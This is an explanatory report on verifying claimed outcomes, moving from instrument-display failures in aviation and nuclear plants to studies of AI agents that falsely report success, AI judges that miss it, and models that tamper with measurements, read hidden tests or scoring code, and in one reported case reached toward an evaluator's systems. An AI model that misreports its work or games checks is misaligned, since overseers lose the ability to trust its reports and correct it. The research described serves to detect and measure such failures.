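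The gap matters because the crossbars may have encouraged the wrong action. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and for all but the last few, the flight director was guiding the pilots towards a climb of 1,400 feet per minute when they needed to lower the nose. AINonline's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012) reported that the crossbars prompted nose-up inputs every time they were visible. The report itself is more cautious, stating that the crew may not have noticed the crossbars appearing and disappearing. A complete recording would have established what the display showed, but not whether the pilots looked at it.

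BEA recommended that regulators require aircraft to record the crossbars' position and the main flight values displayed on the right. It again asked for cameras that film the whole instrument panel, and noted that ten years of similar recommendations had brought no real progress. Recorded values are compact and easy to analyse, but they show only what the software sent to the display, while film shows what appeared there, including cleared messages and a failed screen. Because film may also show people at work, BEA asked for very strict rules on who may view the recordings.

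### Choosing what to display

Separate indicators for the commanded and measured positions would have revealed the stuck valve at Three Mile Island. They need a position sensor and more screen space. They also differ briefly whenever the valve moves, so the software has to allow for travel time before treating a mismatch as a fault. The measured position can be wrong too. According to a US Department of Energy standard, faults in the sensor, transmission or display have made position lights incorrect, sometimes for a long time before anyone noticed. Under the standard, staff should verify a valve's position at the valve itself unless radiation or another hazard prevents it. Some in the industry have not thought a separate indicator worth keeping, and the BWR Owners' Group's *Regulatory Relaxation for the Post Accident SRV Position Indication System* (2004) sought to relax the requirement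 for boiling water reactors.

Displaying the age of each value helps with a different fault, the loss of a sensor's connection. If the screen keeps the last number after the connection fails, the operator can't tell a steady level from an old reading. The age has to count from when the value was measured, not from when it arrived. Displaying the age would not have exposed the tank's frozen sensor, which sent a new "2.0 m" every second. On a screen with hundreds of values, showing every age would make the few that matter hard to find, so designers could show the age only when a value has passed its age limit.

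Marking estimates with a dashed outline or the letters "est.", for example, keeps operators from mistaking an estimate for a measurement. The mark needs to stay with the value when someone copies it into a shift report. But many values on a plant's screens may be estimates, and people stop noticing a mark that appears everywhere. Designers might therefore reserve it for estimates that operators could mistake for measurements, such as a valve position inferred from the water level.

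When a sensor fails, the display can either keep its last value or go blank. A blank prevents people from acting on old data, but it also removes information. An operator who loses a tank's level signal at 2.9 m and rising needs to know that number. A blank can also be ambiguous, as was the silence of Air France 447's stall warning. The warning depended on the angle of attack, which the aircraft's computers treated as invalid whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots. The warning therefore stopped while the aircraft was still stalled, and silence could mean either "no stall" or "no valid data". A better display for the tank would replace the number with "no data" and show the last value and its time in smaller type.

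Alerts that sources disagree draw attention to faults that no single reading reveals. On Air France 447, several systems detected the airspeed problem, but each generated messages about how it was itself affected. No message on the central screen clearly indicated that the speeds disagreed, and the crew never connected the messages with the right procedure. The alert that did not work on most Boeing 737 MAX aircraft was also meant to show that sources disagreed.

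The main argument against such alerts is alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding because most alarms are false or trivial. If a plant has one real disagreement a year and one false alert a day, only one alert in 366 is real. Designers can reduce the number of alerts by raising the threshold or by sending a single message for a shared cause. BEA recommended studying a dedicated warning of this kind, which could have given the pilots more information than the list of failed systems did.

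NRC's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* gives reviewers criteria for the physical and functional characteristics of control-room displays. It includes guidance from NRC research on how staff detect and manage failing instruments and display systems.

### Whether displayed uncertainty improves decisions

Marking a value as uncertain helps only if people use the mark well, and recent experiments with AI give little evidence that they do. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions, each with an answer from a language model. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before deciding. The researchers randomly assigned 48 people to each of four displays: no uncertainty, one uncertainty figure for the whole answer, a figure for each step of the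 reasoning, or shading on each uncertain word.

| Uncertainty display | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| Whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Each reasoning step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Each word | 89% | 57% | 65% |

A useful display would increase agreement with right answers and reduce agreement with wrong ones. None of the three displays did both, and the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Shading individual words raised overall agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Showing figures for each reasoning step made people less confident in their own answers but also less likely to check them. They followed a link on about 32% of questions, compared with 56% without an uncertainty display. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the detailed display let participants judge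 reliability without outside sources, though it did not significantly improve their accuracy.

The uncertainty figures in the experiment came from GPT-4o mini, a small older model, and the researchers deliberately did not select answers for the quality of those figures. Language models are often overconfident when they are wrong, so the experiment tests the display of poor uncertainty estimates more than good ones. With 48 people per group, it could also have missed an improvement of a few percentage points. The researchers compared about ten outcomes, so the smaller effects, such as the rise in agreement, may be due to chance.

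More information about an answer does not necessarily help either. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own, 49.8% after seeing an AI's prediction, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. They became more confident without a matching gain in accuracy. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time. If that rate held for the test questions, participants would have done much better by always accepting its prediction. Judging by the reported statistics, the sample was only about 27 people.

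*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedged wording made users less confident and less likely to accept AI answers, but no more accurate. It also reviews a study by Rechkemmer and Yin in which a model's stated confidence influenced whether people believed its answers, but the accuracy they had observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted them.

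All of this evidence concerns people judging an AI's answers, and none of the experiments labelled values as commanded, measured or estimated. A trained operator who sees the same valve every day may use such labels better than a stranger uses a percentage on a medical question. The experiments are still a reason not to rely on a percentage alone. An operator who reads "Ordered closed, water still entering" has something specific to check, while one who reads "Closed, 97%" has to decide whether a 3% chance that the valve isn't closed justifies a walk to the tank.

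### A new indicator for the inlet valve

The tank's original screen showed only the word "closed", which came from the controller's order. The replacement has separate lines for the order, the valve's position switch and the flow meter, and a headline that combines them. The following table shows the new screen after an order to close the valve at 14:00.

| Situation | Order | Position switch | Inflow | Headline |
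|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valve still moving | Close | Not closed | Falling | Inlet closing |
| Valve shut | Close | Closed | 0 litres/min | Inlet closed |
| Valve stuck partly open | Close | Not closed | 40 litres/min | INLET OPEN: ordered closed, water entering |
| Valve stuck open, switch stuck at "closed" | Close | Closed | 40 litres/min | SOURCES DISAGREE: switch closed, water entering |
| Valve shut, switch signal lost | Close | No data since 14:05 | 0 litres/min | Position unknown; probably closed (est.) |

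The headline "Inlet closed" now requires the switch and the flow meter to agree. The last row uses an estimate because the flow meter also shows 0 when it is not working. The controller's 97% does not appear on the main screen, but the operator can open it along with the readings it is based on.

The valve should shut within 3 seconds of the output changing, so the software waits 10 seconds after ordering it to close before sounding an alarm. Even a fully open valve adds only 1 cm of water in that time. In the original fault, the alarm would have sounded about 50 minutes before the tank overflowed. The operator can silence the alarm, but the headline stays until the readings change.

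This screen would still fail if an attacker or a software fault corrupted everything the display service received. For certain valves on emergency cooling tanks, an NRC position calls for both a display of whether the valve is open or closed and an independent alarm triggered by a sensor on the valve. The water tank can have a cheaper equivalent, a float switch at 2.2 m wired directly to a horn. It needs no software, and a monthly test would show whether it still works.

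The display service records each change to the screen with its time, the exact words, and the identifiers of the readings used to produce them. It also records when the operator opens the page and silences an alarm. If the tank floods after the screen has shown "INLET OPEN" for half an hour, investigators will ask why nobody responded, starting with whether anyone was on duty and how many false alarms the staff had heard that week. If the screen showed "Inlet closed" throughout, they will start by checking the position switch, the flow meter and the rule that produces the headline.

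## Checking whether a task reported as done was done

The tank's new screen shows whether water is entering now, but it can't confirm that reported work was done. Suppose the headline reads "INLET OPEN", a technician clears some grit from the valve and enters "valve repaired", and the headline changes to "Inlet closed". The valve is shut at that moment, but the technician's report is the only evidence on file that it will shut the next time the controller orders it to. Software agents produce the same kind of report when they tell customers that a refund is on its way.

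A *false success* is a report that a task is complete when the physical or database state shows it is not. It is harder to notice than a crash or a refusal because nobody has a reason to check a task that has been reported complete.

### A claim that someone can check

To verify a report that a task was done, the checker has to determine exactly what was claimed, what state would make the claim true, how to check that state without relying on the claimant's account, and for what period the result holds.

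| | Valve repair | Refund by an airline's AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The inlet valve closes when ordered | The airline has refunded the customer's fare |
| State that would make it true | After each of five orders to close, less than 2 litres per minute passes through the inlet pipe | The payments database contains a refund of the right amount, to the right card, for that booking |
| Route to that state | The flow meter, once an inspector has seen it respond to an open valve | A separate program that reads the database, using the booking number in the customer's request |
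| How long the result holds | Until the next work on the valve, and at most a month | Until anyone changes the payment |

The word "repaired" does not specify a state, so no reading could contradict it. Specifying the state also shows the limits of the instruments. The flow meter is accurate to 2 litres per minute, so it cannot confirm that no water is entering. A leak of 1 litre per minute would go unnoticed and, with the drain closed, would raise the water from 2.0 m to the rim in about 33 hours. An inspector could check for that leak by taking two dipstick readings, each accurate to 2 cm. Measurement error alone could make the readings differ by 4 cm, and the leak would take 80 minutes to raise the water that far. The inspector must either wait that long or report only that any inflow is within the flow meter's margin of error.

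A check can miss an agent's mistake if it relies on the agent's report. Suppose the agent misreads a booking number and refunds the wrong customer. A checking program that copies the number from the report will find a refund and pass the task.

If the payments database is offline, the record should contain "not checked". The guard that approves an order beforehand cannot replace this check, because there is no outcome to inspect yet.

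### False success in customer service

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured false success in 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a public test in which AI agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The runs came from eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. After each run, a program compared the final state with the state the task required. By this comparison, 8,146 runs succeeded and 1,730 failed.

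Advani used lists of phrases to sort the failures by the agent's closing message. "Successfully" or "all set" counted as a claim of completion, and "I cannot" or a transfer to a human counted as an admission of failure. Messages that matched both lists or neither went into a third group. A person also labelled a sample of 200 claims and admissions, and those labels agreed with the phrase lists 91.5% of the time.

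| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Admitted failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 20% |

In total, 616 failures were false successes. A company that uses such agents does not know which runs failed, so it needs to know what share of success reports are false. If all 8,146 successful runs also reported success, there were 8,762 success reports, and about 7% were false. On the same assumption, the share is 11% to 12% for the airline and the shop, and 0.4% for the telecoms company. Counting all 361 unclear messages as claims of success would raise the overall share to about 11%.

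GPT-5.2 reported success in 13% of its failures, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking did so in 79%. Qwen3-Max-Thinking is trained to reason at length before it answers, but when it falsely reported success, it reasoned that the action should have worked and did not check whether it had.

In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could also check the state, which may explain the low rate. A customer who sees no signal on the phone can contradict the agent before it closes the case. Advani presents this as an observation because only one domain had this feature, it produced only 15 false successes, and its tasks differ from the others in other ways.

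A second test, AppWorld, doesn't need phrase lists because its agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish. In 1,425 (76%) of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, the agent recorded "success". The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 3 and DeepSeekCoder, which are now old, so the percentage is weak evidence about current agents. The 76% also excludes two agent designs that always recorded "success" when they finished.

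### AI judges and text classifiers

Many companies monitor agents with an *AI judge*, a second language model that reads the transcript and decides whether the agent succeeded. Advani tried five judge models with five sets of instructions on roughly 95 false successes and 105 real ones. The usual score, AUROC, is the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reading transcripts without the agent's closing message, scored 0.64. The same model scored 0.63 when given the full task specification. Judges tended to treat confident wording as evidence of completion, whether or not the agent had succeeded.

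Much simpler programs did better. Advani trained text classifiers on labelled examples to recognise the words and word pairs that accompany false success. They scored between 0.83 and 0.85 on tasks absent from their training data. One took about a thousandth of a second per transcript, compared with about 4 seconds for a judge.

Suppose a company has 1,000 success reports, 70 of them false, and staff have time to review 100. When Advani's classifier flagged 10% of reports, it found 72% of the false ones, and half of its flags were false alarms. Staff who reviewed the flagged reports would therefore catch about 50 false reports and miss about 20.

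According to Advani, the best judge found only 13% of the false successes when flagging the same share of runs, a tenth. That comparison is unfair to the judge because nearly half of the runs in its test were false successes, so even a perfect judge could have found only about a fifth of them at that rate. The classifier still has the higher AUROC, which does not depend on the proportion of false successes. All five judge models are at least a generation old, and a current one may do better.

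The classifiers are also limited because they learn the wording of reports. They scored at most 0.70 when trained on the airline and tested on the shop, or the reverse. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, one classifier recovered to between 0.79 and 0.83. When Advani rewrote admissions of failure in a confident style, about 20% to 25% of both the classifiers' and the judges' verdicts changed. Staff can use a classifier to decide which reports to check first, but someone still has to look in the database.

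### Robots that report success

*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested current models by giving two agents 30 simulated robot tasks, such as solving the Tower of Hanoi and inserting a graphics card. Each agent had to decide when it had finished. A separate program scored the physical result and never showed the agent the score.

Claude Opus 5.5 ended 82.1% of its failed episodes by claiming completion, and GPT-6 Astra ended 70.9% of its failed episodes that way. The agents often made these claims without observing again first, which was the case for 69.7% of Claude's false claims and 92.1% of GPT-6 Astra's in a closer analysis of 23 of the tasks.

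The last camera images an agent received usually contained enough evidence to expose a false claim of success. Bai and colleagues showed only these images to a fresh model, which recognised 70.2% of Claude's false claims and 80.9% of GPT-6 Astra's. The judge for GPT-6 Astra was a fresh instance of the same model, so the agent could have interpreted the images correctly. These judges did far better than Advani's seem to have done, probably because an image of the scene shows the outcome, while a transcript is largely the agent's own account. The percentages cover only false claims, so they don't measure how often the judges would reject real successes.

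A similar test produced much lower rates of false success claims. In *CodeActionBench*, Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had agents write programs for a simulated two-armed robot, with three attempts at each of 25 tasks. GPT-6 Astra claimed success in 3 of its 20 failures. Claude Opus 5 did so in 13 of 38 failures in the researchers' own agent software and in 11 of 41 in Anthropic's Claude Code.

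| Test and model | Failures that ended in a claim of success | Claims of success that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service, eight models | 36% | about 7%, on the assumption above |
| 30 robot tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 26% |
| 30 robot tasks, GPT-6 Astra | 71% | 22% |
| 25 robot tasks, Claude Opus 5, researchers' software | 34% | 27% |
| 25 robot tasks, Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 27% | 27% |
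| 25 robot tasks, GPT-6 Astra | 15% | 5% |

Part of the difference comes from failures in which the agent made no claim. In the tests by Lyu and colleagues, limits on time and tool calls stopped Claude Opus 5 before it could report anything in 11 of its 38 failures and 18 of its 41. It claimed success in almost half of the remaining failures. The form of the report may also matter. Lyu and colleagues' agents ended by filling in a yes-or-no field for success, which makes a failure easy to admit, whereas Bai and colleagues' agents chose between declaring completion and giving up. The tasks and tools also differed. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 71% in one test and 15% in the other, so a rate measured in one setting cannot be treated as a property of the model.

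The last column varies less for Claude, at 26% or 27% in all three rows. Someone who receives a report of success needs this figure, because it is the chance that the report is false.

*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found the highest rates of false reports. Its agents moved through simulated houses with only a camera image at each step and no signal that an action had worked. Each agent had to end the episode with a report such as "success" or "on", which a program compared with the hidden state of the house. The report was false in 54.0% of GPT-5.4's episodes and 69.9% of Claude Sonnet 4's.

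These are shares of all episodes, including the successful ones, so they do not belong in either column of the table. The models are also older and rarely reached the goal. GPT-5.4 reached it in 29% of episodes and Claude Sonnet 4 in 25%. Across the ten models that Chen and colleagues analysed most closely, 65% to 88% of false claims of success came when the agent had made no progress. The data do not show whether the models misjudged the scene or used the report to end the episode.

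Chen and colleagues then told the agents when an object was out of reach or the path was blocked. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of false reports fell by 23 percentage points, but it often ran out of steps instead, and the share of tasks that it both completed and reported correctly rose by less than one point.

A robot can also make the opposite error, completing a task without reporting it. The model InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 of 1,000 episodes, but in 201 of those it continued until it ran out of steps and never reported success. Counting only its reports would miss about half of its successes. Chen and colleagues therefore score the state of the world and the report separately.

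### A checker without the agent's account

The route in the refund example was a program written for one kind of claim. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) tested a general version for agents that do office work on a computer. When the agent says it has finished, a second AI process starts. This process receives the original instruction and access to the machine, but none of the agent's messages, plans or reasons. The software blocks it from editing files.

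The checker has to find the file or database that the instruction refers to and inspect what the agent saved there, because a screen can hide differences in the saved content. A spreadsheet cell, for example, looks the same whether it contains a formula or a typed number. The checker may not rely on a side file that the agent made. If it finds a gap, the agent gets a description of it and tries again, for up to three rounds. In a typical case, the agent had to import 14 events into a calendar. The downloaded file contained all 14, but the calendar had only 8, so the checker rejected the result.

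Yang and colleagues ran the system on 108 long desktop tasks with Claude Opus 4.8. With the check, 29 tasks (26.9%) were fully correct, compared with 25 (23.1%) without it, a difference small enough that chance could account for much of it. The average score with partial credit was 61.6% with the check and 57.5% without.

The checker's final verdicts are more revealing. Three tasks never reached it, and the other 105 came out as follows.

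| Result | Passed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 28 | 1 |
| Imperfect | 68 | 8 |

The checker's rejections were nearly always right, but a pass was very weak evidence that a result was correct. Of the 96 results that passed, 29% were fully correct, compared with 28% of all the results that reached the checker. An owner who labelled those 96 tasks "verified" would have been wrong about most of them, although many of the imperfect results were partly right.

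Yang and colleagues explain that the check is good at finding missing files, unsaved changes and wrong formats, but seldom finds a wrong value. The checker doesn't rely on the agent's account, but it reads the same source documents, tends to interpret them in the same way, and so arrives at the same wrong number. Two level sensors can likewise agree on a wrong reading if both were calibrated with the same faulty ruler. Yang and colleagues attribute only 14 of the imperfect results to structural faults that the check should have caught.

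Hand-written checks for each kind of task are better at catching wrong values, but they take work to write. That work is probably worthwhile for refunds, because an ordinary program can calculate the right amount from the fare rules without interpreting any text.

### Results that expire

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that repair faults in running business software and showed how quickly a valid check can become outdated. In a modified version of one task, a process that the agent could not reach reintroduced the database fault about once per second, so no repair could last. In 17 runs, 11 agents reported that they had resolved the fault and 6 that they had not. All 17 had repaired the ordinary version and reported it correctly.

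Each of the 11 false reports was based on real evidence. The agent had sent a test write to the database, and the write had succeeded just before the fault returned. The test showed only that one write had worked at one time, but the agent reported that the database was repaired.

Repeating the test would have helped, depending on the timing. Suppose writes succeed for the first 0.4 seconds of every second. A single test at a random moment passes 40% of the time, and five tests at random moments all pass only about 1% of the time. But five tests exactly one second apart hit the same point in the cycle, so they either all pass or all fail. A checker who does not know how often a fault recurs should vary the time between tests and keep testing for longer than the fault is likely to take to return.

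The main benchmark continues testing after the agent stops. A program keeps sending traffic to the service for three minutes and restarts the affected part or triggers the fault again. Ten current and recent models failed roughly 1,900 of 3,000 runs. In 782 of these failures, the change was in place when the agent declared success but did not survive the restart or the next trigger. In 756, some of which are also among the 782, the agent declared success while the service was still outside its healthy range.

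Agents also failed in 672 of the 1,638 runs where they took every action in the reference solution, even though a log of their actions would have matched a correct repair. Some of these agents stopped while a backlog was still draining. Others removed the cause but left the damage, such as duplicate records.

Checking for longer did not by itself improve the results, because some agents kept making changes. After a complete fix, 70% of runs with no further changes passed, compared with 53% of runs with further changes, though harder tasks may account for part of that gap. Fu and colleagues found agents that had moved a maintenance window to another unsafe time, or raised a limit too far after setting it correctly. This is a reason to block the checker from making changes, as StateAct does. If a check reveals a problem, the repair should be a new task with its own check.

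Five orders to close are therefore a better test of the inlet valve than one. If the valve first stuck after a power cut, one of the five orders should come after a power cut.

### Checks against the wrong criterion

Agents often check their own work before they report, and those checks can fail even when nobody tampers with a measurement. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 hard command-line tasks that the model Kimi K3 had failed while running in an agent framework called openJiuwen. The agent wrote a final report for 35 of them, and in every report it stated that it had verified all the requirements. In three cases it had noticed a discrepancy but blamed something else, such as its own test program, and the official tests then failed the work on exactly those points.

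The agents did not have the official tests, so they had to write their own. One task was to design the chip for an 8-bit games console whose video output had to match a reference picture pixel by pixel. Kimi K3 built its own model of the console for comparison, and its early repairs cut the mismatch more than a hundredfold. It then compared frame 60 of its model with frame 40 of the chip's output, found no differences, and reported a perfect match. The official test found 123 wrong pixels out of 61,440. When Kimi K3 ran in another company's agent software, it fixed the remaining defect and passed.

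The openJiuwen framework prompts the model to recheck every requirement before it finishes, but this made no difference on the console task. Kimi K3 spent seven more turns rechecking with the same comparison and again reported a perfect match. The prompt appeared in 54 of the 63 tasks in the set and did not decide the outcome in any of the matched runs that Li and colleagues read closely.

The person who sets a task should choose the acceptance test before the work begins. If the agent might tailor its work to the test, that person can keep the test hidden and run it at the end. If the agent has to devise its own test, it should log what it compared as well as the result. A log entry of "no differences" looks like success, but "no differences between frame 60 and frame 40" would make an engineer ask why the frame numbers differ.

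A test can also be right about each step and still miss that the task as a whole failed. For example, a robot can grasp and release every domino correctly but leave them too far apart to topple. Bai and colleagues added automatic checks after each grasp and placement, which agreed with human labels in 88.6% of 149 cases. They ran 60 episodes without the checks, 60 in which the agent received the results, and 60 in which the system also retried failed actions. Without the checks, 14 of 16 failures (87.5%) ended in a claim of completion, compared with 13 of 16 (81.2%) when the agent received the results and 15 of 20 (75.0%) when the system also retried. The retries reduced the share only because more episodes failed, and the number of false claims went up.

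### How much checking is worth paying for

Reading one row of a database costs almost nothing, so a company that can verify a refund this way should do so every time. The decision is harder when a person has to check. Suppose an undetected false refund report costs the company $50 in complaints and repeat calls, and a clerk's check costs $5. If 7% of reports are false, which is Advani's overall figure, a check saves $3.50 on average, less than the $5 it costs.

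A classifier changes which reports are worth checking. Of every 1,000 reports, it flags 100, and half of those are false, so checking a flagged report saves $25 on average. About 20 of the other 900 are false, so checking one of those saves little more than $1. The clerk should therefore check only the flagged reports. This calculation works only if the rates come from the company's own reports, because the classifiers transfer badly from one business to another. It also treats all refunds alike, but a $5,000 refund justifies a check however the classifier rates the report's wording.

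Some checks carry risks. Restarting a repaired service interrupts its users, and opening the inlet valve to test the flow meter lets in water. Fu and colleagues could restart services freely because the customers were simulated. A hospital might have to wait for a quiet hour before restarting a service, and until then the record should list the repair as reported but unverified.

### Outcomes that no database records

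In a simulator, a program can read the exact position of every object, but no such record exists for real objects. When Bai and colleagues moved five of their tasks to a real robot arm, a human operator judged the result of each of the 650 episodes.

A camera can replace the operator only if its images show the difference between success and failure. On the real robot, the two cameras' position estimates for the same object sometimes differed by 1.5 cm. In the simulated T-shirt-folding task, an error of 2 cm covered about eight pixels in the main camera's image, or 2.5 mm per pixel. If the owner accepts errors of up to 5 mm, the judgement depends on about two pixels. A closer camera or a person with a ruler would be a better check than a more capable model using the same image.

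Other outcomes leave nothing to inspect afterwards, so the checker has to arrange to record evidence before the work starts. If the tank's owner wants the inlet pipe flushed for ten minutes each week, nobody can confirm on Friday that it was flushed on Monday unless the flow meter was recording at the time. Lyu and colleagues scored 4 of their 25 tasks by whether a required event had happened during the attempt, because the final state of the scene would not have shown whether it had.

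Databases can also mislead, because many entries only record what someone reported. If a courier's system lists a parcel as delivered, an agent that reads the entry has verified only that the entry exists, and the parcel may still be in the van. To verify the delivery, the company needs evidence from a source other than the courier, such as the recipient or a locker that weighs its contents.

Asking every recipient may cost too much, so the company could contact a random sample that the couriers cannot predict. If 100 recipients all confirm that their parcels arrived, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of its delivery entries are false. That result describes the couriers' reports in general, so the parcels outside the sample remain unverified and their entries should not change.

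## Checking a system that can alter its own measurements

A frozen sensor and an agent that compares the wrong video frames are both wrong by accident. Errors are no longer accidental in this sense when developers train an AI system on measurements it can influence, because training strengthens any behaviour that produces good readings, including behaviour that changes only the readings.

Suppose the tank's owner retrains the controller by trial and error, rewarding it for each minute that all three level sensors read close to 2.0 m. The controller is also allowed to recalibrate the sensors as the temperature changes. It can get the full reward by holding the water at 2.0 m, or by recalibrating the sensors until they read 2.0 m whatever the actual water level. Training favours whichever behaviour is easier to find by trial and error. *Measurement tampering* means making measurements show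 a good outcome that the system did not achieve. It is a form of *reward hacking*, which means satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. Neither term implies an intention to deceive.

After such training, agreement among the sensors is much weaker evidence. Suppose the controller fails to hold the level, and each sensor independently has a 5% chance of wrongly reading 2.0 m. All three will be wrong together in 1 of every 8,000 failures. If the controller also recalibrates all three to read 2.0 m in 1% of its failures, false agreement becomes about 80 times as common. A fourth sensor would cut the accidental rate to 1 in 160,000, but the 1% would stay the same if the controller could recalibrate that sensor too. Training can produce false agreement without anyone planning it, unlike the attack on a power grid's meters.

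### The diamond in the vault

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety, described the general problem in 2021 with the example of an AI that operates a vault to protect a diamond. The owners watch through cameras. They train the AI to predict what the cameras will show after any sequence of actions, then choose a sequence whose predicted image includes the diamond. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera, the image looks the same.

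To predict that image, the AI may have to work out that the photograph is there. It then has information the owners lack. *Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of getting such information out of the AI.

The owners could train the AI to answer "Is the diamond in the vault?" using cases where they know the answer. Two ways of answering fit this training equally well. The AI can report what it has worked out about the diamond, or it can work out what a person would conclude from the cameras and give that answer. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* calls the second a *human simulator*. Both methods give the same answer in every case that people understand, so more training examples of the same kind cannot distinguish between them. They differ only when the cameras mislead people, which is when the owners need the answer.

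### Redwood's benchmark of 2023

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, presents four datasets for studying this problem experimentally. Each text in the datasets comes with several yes-or-no measurements and a true outcome that is withheld from the detection methods.

| Dataset | Text | Measurements | True outcome |
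|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A short program in which a "robber" and a "protector" change a simulated vault | The vault's shine, hardness and printed description | The diamond is still there |
| Generated stories | A story about an AI with a profit target | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transactions | The money is in the account |
| Text properties | A passage with instructions to revise it if certain conditions hold | Three questions about the revised passage | One particular condition holds |
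| Function correctness | A programming problem, a proposed solution and 5 to 10 tests | Whether each test passes | The solution is correct |

Each dataset has a *trusted set* of simple cases in which the measurements always match the truth. The larger *untrusted set* also includes *fake positives*, cases in which all the measurements are positive but the true outcome is negative. In one example, the robber takes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, and the protector has altered the code that reports the other two measurements. Each version of the diamond dataset had 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted training programs. Of the untrusted programs, 40% were real positives and 10% were fake positives.

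The researchers first trained a language model to predict the measurements. Most of their methods then added a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. The probe that did best overall learned to distinguish trusted cases from cases in which the measurements disagreed. If one camera shows a diamond and another shows an empty vault, for example, something has probably interfered with a camera. The researchers hoped this probe would also recognise tampering that had falsified every measurement. A "dirtiness" probe learned to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted ones, on the assumption that fake positives would look the strangest. Other methods removed information about the measurements before training the probe, or left certain examples out of the model's training.

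On the diamond programs, the disagreement probe had an AUROC of 0.93 and the dirtiness probe 0.91. AUROC, used earlier for AI judges, here measures how well a probe ranks real positives above fake ones. With thresholds meant to let through 5% of the fake positives, the probes let through 3.8% and 3.5%. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.93 and a threshold this strict would also reject more than a third of the real positives.

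The methods did worse on the other datasets. The disagreement probe was the best method on the stories but was far from perfect. On text properties, it beat the simple baselines but did not come close to a probe trained on the true answers. On function correctness, no method beat the simplest baselines. According to the paper's text, no method came close to a probe trained on the true answers on the diamond programs, but its summary table lists four that did.

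The datasets also differ from real tampering. The researchers generated the fake positives instead of training an AI to produce them, so nothing in the data had adapted to evade a probe. In two of the datasets, failed tampering never leaves strong evidence. The function correctness dataset is closest to a real engineering task, but the model sees the tests, which Roger and colleagues call very unrealistic. Training could also remove the cases that the best probe learns from, because a system rewarded for good measurements learns to avoid half-successful tampering, which makes the measurements disagree.

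### Tests and graders in 2025 and 2026

Current models interfere with tests often enough to make some results unusable. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) got 11.3 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. It considered neither figure a robust measurement. In some attempts, the model extracted information about hidden tests. According to URIBurner's summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating.

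*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports attempts to cheat by every model the institute checked. In one cybersecurity test that was impossible to solve because of a configuration error, a model set off a security alert by running code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation system. The Chinese outlet 字母榜 reports in *AI作弊不稀奇，它还懂“抗拒从严，回家过年”* (2026) that five agents gained control of parts of OpenAI's internal research systems during a July 2026 test at the company. Some agents changed the test's settings, and others read the scoring code.

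Cheating rates differ greatly between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, an AI safety firm, covers 25 scenarios and counts the runs in which an agent cheats, by tampering with the scorer or in some other way. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the tracker's figures as 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

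Instructions reduce cheating but do not reliably prevent it. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) put the solution and hidden tests for each of 89 programming tasks in a folder the agent could open. Software recorded any access to these files, so nobody had to interpret what the agent wrote. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent accessed them.

| Model | No instruction | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Warned of an information leak | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
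|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

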